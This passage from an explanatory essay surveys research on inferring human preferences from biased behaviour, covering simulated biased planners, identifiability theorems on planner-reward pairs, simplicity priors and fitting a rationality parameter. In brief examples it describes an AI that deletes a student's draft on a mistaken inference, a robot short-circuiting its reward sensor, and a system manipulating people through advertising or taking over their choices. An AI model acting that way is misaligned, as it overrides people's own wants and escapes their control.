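| The discounting | Myopia (a lower γ, or a fixed number of steps) or hyperbolic discounting | Gives too little weight to later rewards |

Each bias has a number that sets its strength. In the illusion of control, for example, the person raises every probability to the power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. She sees the world as it is when n = 1, as almost deterministic when n is large, and as almost pure chance when n is close to zero.

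Chan and colleagues then simulated people with each bias and tested how well an observer who knew the exact bias could infer their rewards. They generated 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated by Bayes' rule. They scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it finally assigned to the true reward function. Lower is better, and an observer who has seen no behaviour scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

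In simulations by Chan and colleagues, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the simulated person revealed more about her rewards than a rational person did. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. Strong optimism did best, followed by an illusion-of-control setting of n = 0.1 (really an illusion of having no control) and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. These results are for the best setting of each bias, and many other settings, particularly extreme ones, made inference worse.

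A biased person's behaviour can vary more with her rewards than a rational person's does. Chan and colleagues show this in a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two rewards. A rational agent goes around a hole to the larger reward, worth 4, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. An agent who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so an observer can tell from her path whether it is worth 1 or nothing.

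The same thing happened in a simulated driving task. A driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, while keeping up her own speed. The four candidate reward functions differed only in how much she cared about speed. The observer's log loss was 0.690 when she planned three steps ahead, 0.824 when she planned five, and 1.383 when she planned seven. Knowing nothing would give ln 4, or 1.386, so the most far-sighted driver revealed almost nothing. She merged between the two cars however much she cared about speed. The short-sighted drivers did so too if they cared little about speed, but if they cared a lot they left the road to overtake. The losses are about what one would expect. Narrowing four candidates to two gives ln 2, or 0.693, and if one of the four leads to distinctive behaviour while the other three look alike, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or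 0.824.

Chan and colleagues also prove two propositions about how large the effect can be. They measure how informative a planner is by the mutual information between the reward function and the policy, which is the average amount by which knowing the whole policy reduces an observer's uncertainty about the reward. The first proposition is that for state spaces of any size, there are problems where a rational agent's policy carries no information about the reward while some irrational agent's policy identifies it completely. In the proof, one action is best under every candidate reward function. A rational agent always takes that action, while the irrational agent uses a different policy for each reward function. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody behaves like this irrational agent.

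The second proposition replaces the code with Boltzmann noise, using a single state and two actions. One action has reward 0 and the other has reward θ, a whole number from 1 up to any limit. A rational person always takes the second action, so her choices carry no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3, so her policy identifies θ exactly. In practice, telling larger rewards apart would take many observations, because she takes the worse action only about once in 8,100 choices if θ is 9 and once in 22,000 if θ is 10.

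### When the observer has the wrong bias

All of those results assume that the observer knows the bias. Chan and colleagues next gave the observer the default assumption, Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, while the simulated people kept their biases. Inference became much worse, and could be worse than if the observer had kept his prior. The loss from using the wrong model was far larger than the differences between biases under the right model.

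Observing an agent can leave someone worse off than knowing nothing, for the same reason that the noise model failed with the dieter. With 64 candidate reward functions, an observer who knows nothing gives the true one a probability of about 1.6%, for a log loss of 4.16. One who has become confident in the wrong answer may give it 0.1%, for a log loss of 6.9. On the ice, an agent who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the nearby reward because she cannot see the distant one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better, and he becomes surer of this with each further step she takes.

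The observer's model of the bias didn't have to be exact to help. An observer who modelled the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. He also did better if he mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, modelling someone who plans a fixed number of steps as someone with a low γ, or the reverse. But the observer needs a precise model of a person's bias to learn more from her than from a rational person.

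This is probably the best argument for writing biases into the model, since it means a rough description from psychology may be enough. How far it holds in general is a mathematical question about misspecification, which 20 small random MDPs and a few driving runs don't answer. The people in the study were also all simulated, with one bias each. Chan and colleagues explain that they couldn't have used real people, because an experimenter can't assign someone a bias, people have several at once, and there is no independent record of what anyone wants. Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem, because biases may affect their answers too.

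### The student who misses a deadline

A rough description of a person's bias helps only if it identifies roughly the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy: people underestimate how long their own tasks will take. The student wanted to finish on time but falsely believed the work would take two weeks.

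If the observer's model includes hyperbolic discounting but not the planning fallacy, the observer may conclude that a student who gives up a night's sleep to write enjoys writing all night. In that model, people give most weight to immediate rewards, so the student is probably getting something out of that night. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that acts on this conclusion and deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

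One can add the planning fallacy to the model and infer from the data whether the student has it. Evans and colleagues did this with false beliefs about restaurants, and it's a reasonable response to any particular example. But each addition gives the model another way to explain the same behaviour. A false belief, impatience or a liking for late nights could each explain why the student works late. To tell which, the observer would need other evidence, such as the student having booked a holiday for the third week.

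Economists have studied late work more rigorously. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) considers an agent who must complete a task by a deadline and an analyst who sees only when the agent completes it. The agent may be present-biased, which here means that she multiplies all future costs and benefits by a factor below 1. But a patient person may also put things off, hoping that tomorrow will be more convenient.

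A patient agent and a present-biased one can be impossible to tell apart by when they do a task. In a two-day example, the task must be done today or tomorrow, and the agent learns how much effort it takes each day only on that day. A patient agent whose effort is spread evenly between 0 and 1 expects it to be 0.5 tomorrow, so she does the task today whenever it takes less than 0.5, which is half the time. A present-biased agent who multiplies tomorrow's effort by 0.7 counts an expected 0.5 as 0.35. If the task takes her 0.2 on half of all days and 0.8 on the rest, she also does it today half the time.

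Heidhues and Strack prove a much more general result. They assume that the analyst knows the exact probability of completion on every day, and that costs and benefits come from the same distribution each day. Any pattern in which the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches can then be reproduced exactly with any degree of present bias, including none, by choosing a suitable distribution of costs and benefits. The result holds for agents who are either sophisticated or fully naive.

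An analyst can still get an estimate by assuming a particular distribution, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption. In one example, the agent has no present bias, so the true present-bias factor is 1, and her costs follow a uniform distribution. An analyst who correctly guesses the mean and variance but assumes a normal, log-normal, logistic or extreme-value distribution estimates a factor between 0.561 and 0.819. Some of these wrong models fit the data almost perfectly, so the analyst can't rely on the fit to detect the error.

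Studies of procrastination suggest more than one cause. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, tracked people's progress through a long real-world task and found that those who discounted future rewards more also procrastinated more. This supports the hyperbolic model as part of the explanation. But people also put off tasks with immediate benefits, such as redeeming a gift voucher, and *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* cites this as a limitation of the standard discounting models. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Understanding Procrastination* considers another possible cause, that people misjudge the value of starting work. Counting the planning fallacy, a modeller who wants to write the bias behind late work into a planner has at least three candidates, and one student may well have all of them.

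Lists of biases are also never complete. Shah and colleagues think it hopeless to know exactly which bias a person is displaying, so they argue for learning the planner from data. They concede that if we knew all the biases in advance, it would be better to use them. A defender of hand-written biases can reply that the noise model is also a list, with one entry, and that a longer list is better even if it is incomplete. This reply works if the missing biases are small, or if they resemble ones already on the list, as the two kinds of short-sightedness did. The planning fallacy and hyperbolic discounting don't resemble each other in this way, because the first is a mistake about facts and the second is a change in what the student wants.

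### Tests on human behaviour

Recent work has made the hand-written models much more realistic. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who can't attend to everything. Each driver picks which objects on the road to track, weighing the benefit of a better plan against the effort of tracking more objects, and then plans as if the others didn't exist. Habit also affects the choice, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice and drive over it.

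In the first test, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and estimated the habits from 125 short drives each. The estimates were good for a tendency to ignore traffic cones, where the penalty for hitting one is small, and worse for a tendency to ignore parked cars. Overlooking a parked car can lead to such a large penalty that the simulated driver usually attends to it whatever her habits, so the habit has little effect on her driving. This makes dangerous biases harder to detect, though they are the ones an observer would most like to find. Banerjee and colleagues later used traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but the drivers were still artificial. The method also estimates biases when the rewards are known, whereas IRL has to infer the rewards too.

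In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that people plan arbitrarily far ahead. Their model instead combines several planners that share one reward function but count rewards over different numbers of steps, from two to ten for the pedestrians and from 12 to 24 (about 2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for the drivers. Another component weights the planners according to the situation, so the model can represent someone who looks further ahead on an empty pavement than in front of a car, or the reverse.

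They tested the models on episodes that they had held back from training:

| Model | Pedestrians: actions predicted | Drivers: actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

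Each step towards a more human planner improved the predictions on both tasks. Behavioural cloning still predicted best, unsurprisingly, since it is trained only to predict actions. But as with the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, predictive accuracy is weak evidence that a model has correctly inferred what people want.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the inferred foresight reflects something real about the participants. Among the drivers, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about impulsive action shifted their planning depth more when a car was close ahead (a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for task performance). Among the pedestrians, the corresponding correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. The drivers' measure also reproduced poorly when the researchers retrained the model from a different random start, so it is not very reliable.

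Across participants, the rewards inferred with limited foresight had an average correlation with those from standard IRL of about 0.75 on the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway task. For comparison, rewards from repeated runs of a single method correlated at between 0.80 and 0.88. The more realistic planner therefore clearly changed the predictions of people's behavior but had a fairly small effect on the inferred rewards. Perhaps standard IRL already had these rewards roughly right and unlimited foresight is a harmless assumption on a simulated road, or perhaps both methods are wrong in the same way. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because nobody knows the 99 participants' true reward functions.

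## The view that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

Even with much more data, the experiments on pedestrians and drivers might not have shown which model had found the right rewards. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, considered the case of unlimited data in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015).

Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table includes her choices among lunches she will never be offered and her answers to questions. The observer's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem, and he thought even this version was far from solved.

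The table already predicts her choices perfectly, so a system that follows it will do exactly as well as she does. To do better, the system has to depart from the table, but only where she makes mistakes. The dieter's mistakes could be the times she buys or the times she abstains, and the table doesn't show which. A model of her mistakes would identify them, which is why Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought".

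The observer can't get this model by the usual method of fitting it to data. Machine learning ranks models by how accurately they predict, and two models can predict the same purchases but classify different ones as mistakes. Christiano is also pessimistic about specifying the mistakes by hand, because he expects a full account of how people fall short of their goals to be about as hard to write as a full account of human behaviour. He accepts that a simple error model can work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

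Christiano argued that inferring preferences from behaviour is hard. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that it is impossible unless the observer assumes something about the planner. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, which contains the proof, is an early version of their paper on Occam's razor.

### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof, which they call trivial, is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. An observer who knows only the policy and assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

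Suppose the woman in the canteen is fresh or sluggish each day and eats cake or salad, so there are four possible policies. The observer considers three reward functions: she likes cake more, she likes salad more, or she doesn't care. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of the three reward functions, so there are 4³ = 64 possible planners. The observer then learns that she eats salad when fresh and cake when sluggish. Whichever reward function is true, exactly 16 of the 64 planners produce this policy. If he initially thought all planners were equally likely, the policy has a probability of one quarter under each reward function, so his beliefs about what she wants don't change.

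He has still learned something about which combinations of planner and reward function are possible. If she likes salad more, her planner goes wrong on sluggish days, and if she likes cake more, it goes wrong on fresh days. Observation restricts the pair but not the reward function on its own. Evans and colleagues inferred from Alice's walk to the doughnut shop that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive, and Armstrong and Mindermann see the same pattern there. Evans and colleagues could still infer preferences because they considered only six planners, none of which tends to choose what the agent wants least. Armstrong and Mindermann don't criticise them for this, since any method has to assume something.

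*Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) shows that consistent behaviour need not be evidence of a rational planner when an economist sees only how many people choose each option. Suppose that half of a canteen's customers take cake and half take salad, both from a full menu of cake, salad and fruit and on days when the fruit has run out. The natural explanation is that half of them always prefer cake and half always prefer salad, but the totals would be the same if every customer switched from one to the other when the fruit ran out. In that case, no fixed ranking of the three foods could explain any customer's choices.

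This example is fragile. If 51% take cake from each menu, at most 49% can be switching from cake to salad, so at least 2% must have taken cake both times. An economist who could follow individual customers would also notice the switching. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is harder to avoid because it applies even when the observer knows everything one person would do.

### Three degenerate pairs

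The planner in the proof is odd, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe other pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy equally well. In a variant of the lunch example, the woman still chooses salad when fresh and cake when sluggish, but lunch no longer affects how she feels the next day, so only the immediate reward matters.

| Planner | Cake, fresh | Salad, fresh | Cake, sluggish | Salad, sluggish | Lunches that maximise the reward |
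|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the highest reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Salad when fresh, cake when sluggish |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Cake when fresh, salad when sluggish |
| Greedy when fresh, gives in to cake when sluggish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Salad every day |

In the first row, she wants nothing and acts out of habit. In the second, she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does, so she never makes a mistake. The third row reverses every sign in the second, so she dislikes everything she does and always fails to get what she wants. Only the last row resembles an explanation a friend might give. All four predict the same lunches, but a system that chose her lunch by maximising the reward would serve her something different in each case.

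Nobody would believe the first three explanations, but more ordinary ones can conflict in the same way. Readers discussing *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning because she can't wake up without it, but who would rather drink less. A system that understood this would help her cut down. But she has never taken heroin, and if she tried it she would probably want more. A system could conclude that she wants heroin and that her abstaining is the mistake. Each conclusion combines her behaviour with a theory of where she goes wrong. Most people would accept the first conclusion and reject the second, but not because the first fits her behaviour better.

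### How much a system could lose

A system that acts on the wrong reward function loses value for the person it serves. Regret measures this loss as the value of the best policy for the true reward function minus the value of the policy the system follows.

Suppose the system has to choose one of two actions, each with an unknown reward between −1 and 1. If it picks either one outright, the worst case is that the chosen action is worth −1 and the other is worth 1, for a regret of 2. If it tosses a fair coin, its average reward in that case is 0 when it could have been 1, so its worst-case regret is 1. No other strategy does better, because a system that takes the first action with probability q has an average regret of 2q when the first is worth −1 and the second 1, and 2(1 − q) when the rewards are swapped. The larger of these is never below 1.

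Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the same holds in any MDP: the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half of the highest regret that any policy could have. The proof compares each reward function R with its negative. Write V for the value of the system's policy under R, and V*(R) for the value of the best policy under R. Reversing the rewards changes the value of the system's policy to −V, so its two regrets are

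under R: V*(R) − V

under −R: V*(−R) + V

The regrets under R and −R add up to V*(R) + V*(−R), whatever the system does, so at least one of them is at least half of this sum. The sum is also the regret of the worst possible policy under R. Choosing the R with the largest sum gives the theorem.

Observing the person, even for ten years, doesn't improve the bound, because everything she does is compatible with both R and −R.

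*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already proved the same bound for agents that receive faulty reward signals. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. If the robot knows nothing about what faults are possible, it cannot tell whether the false reading is this one or the one it gets for baking cakes. For every possible world there is another in which the true rewards are reversed and a different fault produces the same readings.

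*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar theorem about the share of attainable value that a policy loses. If either of two states could carry the true reward, the best policy alternates between them and loses half of the attainable value whichever state does.

These are all worst cases. A system that serves salad to a woman who likes salad has no regret, even if its reasons were poor. Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, because if any fault is possible, the reading need not have any connection to the truth. They take it as a reason to state precisely how the two are related. Similarly, in IRL the observer has to restrict the possible planners, and the obvious way is to prefer simple ones.

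### Whether simplicity helps

The paper's main new result is that the simplest planner-reward pair that fits an agent's behaviour is probably not the true one. A prior that gives simpler explanations a higher probability therefore probably won't lead an observer to the true pair, although preferring simplicity works for many scientific problems of the same form. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, and everyone draws the line.

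The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list could reproduce it.

A few more lines turn the shortest program for the woman's policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the first pair, the planner runs the policy program and the reward function always returns 0. For the second, the planner takes the action with the highest reward, and the reward function runs the policy program and returns 1 for the action it outputs and 0 for any other. The third pair adds a couple of minus signs to the second.

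Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if basic operations like these add at most c bits to a program. The operations are building each degenerate pair from a policy, applying a planner to a reward function to get a policy, and reversing the signs of a pair. With K for complexity, this gives two inequalities:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c, for every compatible pair (p, R)

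The second holds because running any compatible pair produces the policy. Together, the two bounds mean that each degenerate pair is at most 2c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. If the policy takes a million bits and c is 100, every compatible pair is at least 999,900 bits long and the degenerate pairs are at most 1,000,100 bits long.

This doesn't yet show that a preference for simplicity selects a degenerate pair. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair 200 bits shorter than another is about 10⁶⁰ times as probable. If the sensible pair were the shortest, the observer could still find it. The argument therefore also requires the sensible pair to be longer than the degenerate ones.

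### What is proved and what is conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is longer because it contains more information. In each state, the highest available reward can be subtracted from the reward of the action she chooses. In the table above, the first two pairs give 0 in both states, and the third gives −1 in both. The sensible pair gives 0 when she is fresh and −1 when she is sluggish, showing where she goes wrong. For a real person, the list of these values would cover every situation in her life, including every temptation, slip and sacrifice for the future. A program for the sensible pair can generate both her policy and this list. If no short program can compute the list from the policy alone, the sensible pair must be longer than the degenerate pairs, which need little more than the policy.

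Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the list is hard to compute. When they submitted the paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer objected that they hadn't justified this assumption. The formal version required the list to add more than 5C bits to the policy, where C is a constant like the c above, and the reviewer thought the 5 was there only to make the proof work. C could be big because it has to be large enough for several different operations, and the result weakens exponentially as C grows. The reviewer found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score. But the published version still states the claim as a conjecture, so the paper can't be cited as proof that the sensible pair is more complex.

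The conjecture is open to serious doubt because behaviour has causes, and the shortest program for a person's policy might work by representing what she wants and how she plans. The sensible pair would then already be the shortest way of writing the policy, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they add code to that program. The complexity of human wants and biases isn't evidence for or against the conjecture, because the policy they produce is complicated too.

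The doubt assumes that the brain divides fairly neatly into a part that wants and a part that plans. Christiano thinks it doesn't, and describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes shaped by evolution. The shortest program for a person's behaviour would then have many parts, and somebody would still have to decide which of them count as preferences. The conjecture is plausible, but it depends on a guess about brains as well as on mathematics.

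### Reversing every sign

A second result about simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair produces the same policy as the original. The two pairs also have almost the same complexity, since reversing signs adds at most c bits in either direction, and c should be small because the reversal takes only a minus sign or two.

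The original isn't necessarily simpler. A program can find the best route for a driver by looking for the highest reward or the lowest penalty. The two versions calculate the same thing with opposite signs and are about equally long, so simplicity can't settle whether the number in the program measures what the driver wants or what he wants to avoid. At best, it would favour one version by a few bits, depending on whether the language happens to have a shorter command for finding a maximum or a minimum.

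Observing more tasks doesn't help either. If p(R) gives the right policy in the canteen, in a restaurant and on a motorway, then so does −p(−R), because the equation holds in each of them. The same problem applies to interviews. A woman who says she likes salad may be reporting a preference, or she may do the opposite of what would serve her wants, in conversation as well as at lunch. The second explanation is absurd, but every answer she could give fits both.

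The usual requirement that β be positive rules out the reversed pair, but only by assumption.

### Other measures of simplicity

Every statement about complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the sensible pair is very short in some languages. Someone could design one with a single symbol for "likes salad but gives in to cake when tired". But they would have to know already which pair was sensible to pick such a language on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim is about languages that nobody has tailored this way, and they don't have a precise definition of those.

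Another idea is to count running time as well as length. The greedy planner checks the reward of every action, and each check runs the whole policy program again. With a hundred actions, the planner takes about a hundred times as long as the policy. The penalty is only about 7 bits if the measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, but it could be very large if the measure adds the running time itself.

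The pair that ignores the reward doesn't have this problem, because its planner runs the policy program once, and this one pair is enough to defeat the idea. Armstrong and Mindermann can also remove the problem from the other two degenerate pairs by letting the planner read the reward function's code. The planner can then detect that the code is a wrapped copy of the policy and run that copy once.

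Penalising the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner doesn't help, because the first degenerate pair has the simplest possible reward function and the other two have very simple planners. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three pairs. But one can mix the pairs, for example by using the first on fresh days and the second on sluggish days, and adjust the mixture until the complexities match. This mixture may not be the simplest pair that qualifies, but there is no reason to think that a sensible pair would be simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann add that most such proposals they have heard come from a wish to escape the result rather than from a theory of planners and rewards.

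### The comparison with physics

The argument might seem to prove too much, since a similar one could be made about physics. Physicists also explain what they observe in two parts, as laws of nature acting on initial conditions, and some of the possible explanations are degenerate. For example, the universe could have begun as an empty void, with a single law that everything we have observed then happens. Physicists don't take this as a reason to distrust simplicity.

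*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. The two theories make identical predictions, so no observation will change their relative probability. An engineer can use either theory to put a satellite in orbit, but the choice matters for preferences, because two planner-reward pairs with identical predictions can lead a system that maximises the reward to do opposite things.

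This explains why physicists can accept the ambiguity when the theories agree about every possible experiment. If the theories disagree about an experiment, physicists can run it. An observer who knows a person's whole policy would learn nothing new from an experiment, because he can already predict what she would do in it.

The comparison also helps to answer another reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, who objected that it included no experiments with people and that existing IRL methods perform well despite the ambiguity. Those methods do perform well at imitation, which the reviewer called the usual purpose of IRL. But a system could imitate the woman perfectly with any pair in the table, and the choice matters only when the system replaces the planner with a better one.

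### When the system can change what people do

The ambiguity is more worrying if the system can influence the person as well as observe her. A system that shows people a manipulative advertisement may infer from their purchases that they like the product.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person who follows one policy if left alone and another after the system intervenes. Under one pair of planner and reward function that fits her behaviour, she is always rational and her wants change. Under another, her wants stay the same, but her planner stops responding to them after the intervention. Her behaviour therefore can't show whether an intervention such as an advertisement gave her a new preference or overrode an old one.

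A system may have a reason to intervene even if it assigns a low probability to the first explanation. Suppose salad is worth 0.5 to her and cake 0.48, and advertisements would make her eat cake every day. The system assigns a 10% probability to the first explanation, that her wants would really change, in which case cake would be worth 1 to her. The expected value of advertising is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.532, which is higher than the 0.5 she gets without it.

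If she is imperfectly rational, the system could get her more reward by taking over her decisions, even if it were sure of her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their model has no concept of self-determination, which most people would presumably appeal to if they objected.

### How people manage it

People work out what others want all the time, and they often reach the same conclusions. The participants who watched a dot move through a maze gave similar judgements about its goal, and most people who hear about the student's missed deadline know that he wanted to meet it. If the theorem is right, this raises the question of how they do it.

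Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people share assumptions they didn't learn by observation. Humans classify emotions, biases and rational acts in roughly similar ways, so they agree about which behaviour is irrational far more than they would by chance. The theorem would apply to a child who had only other people's behaviour to learn from, so if she ends up interpreting people as everyone else does, she must have started with some assumptions already.

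Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who share a wrong assumption would also agree. But it means that the missing assumptions exist in some form, and that human judgements might reveal them.

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption normative if it lets an observer favour one planner-reward pair over another even though both produce the same policy. Because the policy is the same, no behaviour could confirm or refute such an assumption. The simplest way to write one down is to change the prior over pairs before any observation.

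Their example is a contestant at a spelling bee who has to spell "normative". He says N, O, A, then swears, calls himself an idiot, blushes and looks at his feet. These reactions are also behaviour, and someone who wanted to misspell the word and look ashamed could have acted the same way. An observer can infer that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly by assuming that shame and regret are signs of having acted against one's own wants.

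A system that took this assumption too literally might try to minimise expressions of regret by making people unable to express any. Armstrong and Mindermann also don't want a person to have to label every instance of shame by hand. They hope for a small set of assumptions that would exclude most of the wrong pairs and still work in new situations. Several algorithms for learning planners already rely on extra assumptions, though their designers don't always call those assumptions normative.

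### Wants, mistakes and Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's eighteenth-century claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In their version, the reward function is the "ought" and the behaviour is the "is". An observer can infer the reward function from behaviour only by assuming something about how the reward function influences behaviour, and in IRL that assumption is the planner.

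The comparison is apt in one way, because in both cases more facts of the same kind will never close the gap. But it can also mislead, because what a woman wants for lunch seems to be a fact about her, not a moral judgement. Similarly, two clocks can show the same time with different mechanisms inside, and the difference is a factual one that can be found by opening them. The theorem is about what an observer can learn from behaviour alone, so it leaves open that knowledge of a person's brain would help.

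Examining the brain's mechanisms might not be enough, however. Suppose a scientist finds the mechanism that produces a dieter's craving and the one that produces her resolution to abstain. He now knows why she buys a doughnut on some days and not on others. But to say which mechanism represents her preference and which interferes with it, he needs a view about what makes something a person's own preference. Here the comparison with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" seems right. Christiano similarly wrote that cognitive science might answer the question of what people want, but would more likely show that the question was badly defined. He thinks the best single guess at what the brain is optimising is reproductive success, and people don't want a machine to help them with only that.

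The post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" with a "preference stance". In the intentional stance, one treats something as having beliefs and desires because this makes it easier to predict, as when a chess player assumes that the computer wants to win. One takes the preference stance to find out what someone wants and then provide it. If the chess player's assumption is wrong, the computer's moves will soon surprise her, but an observer who is wrong about the dieter's preferences may never be surprised by her behaviour.

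## Learning how rational the agent is, as a single number

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, but in practice observers usually specify nearly all of it in advance. The most modest form of joint learning keeps the Boltzmann model, in which mistakes are noise, and estimates only the rationality parameter β along with the reward. This doesn't solve the problem the theorem identifies, because the Boltzmann model with a positive β is already a strong assumption. It may still be better than setting β to 1 out of habit.

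### Caring more or choosing better

The woman who picks cake over salad nine times in ten reveals only the product of β and the reward gap, which is ln 9, or about 2.20. She may care a great deal and choose carelessly (a gap of 22 and a β of 0.1), or care very little and choose carefully (a gap of 0.22 and a β of 10). Longer tasks have the same problem, because doubling every reward doubles the value of every action, and halving β cancels this out.

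So β has no definite meaning until something fixes the scale of the reward. The observer can fix it by convention, for example by declaring that the agent's favourite lunch is worth 1 more than her least favourite. He then gets a definite β, but it still depends on both how much she cares and how well she chooses.

Alternatively, he can assume that several people share the same reward function. Suppose that cake is worth 1 more than salad to two colleagues, and that one picks cake 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their values of β are

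ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

A shared reward function determines only the ratio of the two values. If the shared gap were 2, both values would be half as large, but the first would still be 5.4 times the second.

The ratio is enough to weigh one person's choices against another's. Suppose the careful colleague picks soup over a sandwich and the careless one picks the sandwich. The observer thinks one meal is worth 1 more than the other but doesn't know which. The careful colleague's choice multiplies the odds that soup is worth more by 9, and the careless colleague's choice divides them by 1.5, so soup is ahead by six to one. It would take six careless colleagues to outweigh one careful one.

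This depends on the two colleagues having the same reward. The second colleague may choose well but not care much about cake. If so, the observer will wrongly discount his choice of sandwich, which he may care about a lot. Their choices between cake and salad can't show whether he is less rational or cares less about cake.

### Calibrating on a known reward

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues fix the scale by giving people a reward function to pursue. In their experiments, a robot has to learn how much a person values squares of different colours in a grid. During a calibration phase, the researchers choose the values and ask the person for feedback as if they were her own. β is then the only unknown, and the researchers pick the β that makes her feedback most probable.

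A person can give a robot feedback by demonstrating a route, by choosing the better of two routes, or by picking the point where the robot should stop on its planned route. Each kind of feedback gets its own rationality value, β. Earlier work mostly used one fixed value for all of them, although steering a robot can be much harder than comparing two routes.

In the simulations, the observer fitted β using five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then saw five more about an unknown one. When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational but very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of 1 and about the same regret as the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

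The two colleagues can illustrate why. Suppose the observer sees one of them choose between soup and a sandwich five times, and as before he considers only a gap of 1 in either direction. His average log loss depends on the person's true β and on the β he assumes:

| Person | Observer assumes β = 0.41 | Observer assumes β = 2.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Careless (right 60% of the time) | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| Careful (right 90% of the time) | 0.20 | 0.03 |

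An observer who had seen no choices would score ln 2, or 0.69. If he treats the careful colleague as careless, he is less confident than he could be, but he still learns something. He scores worse than if he had seen nothing when he treats the careless colleague as careful, because in about a third of cases that colleague picks the worse lunch at least three times out of five, and the observer then trusts those choices far too much.

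Ghosal and colleagues conclude that an observer who can't estimate β accurately should err on the low side. In support, they prove that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. They also claim that a low β does no harm if the person never makes a mistake, because the true reward function is then a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the observer assumes. This seems to overlook the problem of scale. If the person picks cake, a reward gap of 2 makes that choice more probable than a gap of 1 does, even if the true gap is 1. The claim holds when the candidate reward functions differ only in which option they favour, as in the table.

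### Fitting β to people with systematic biases

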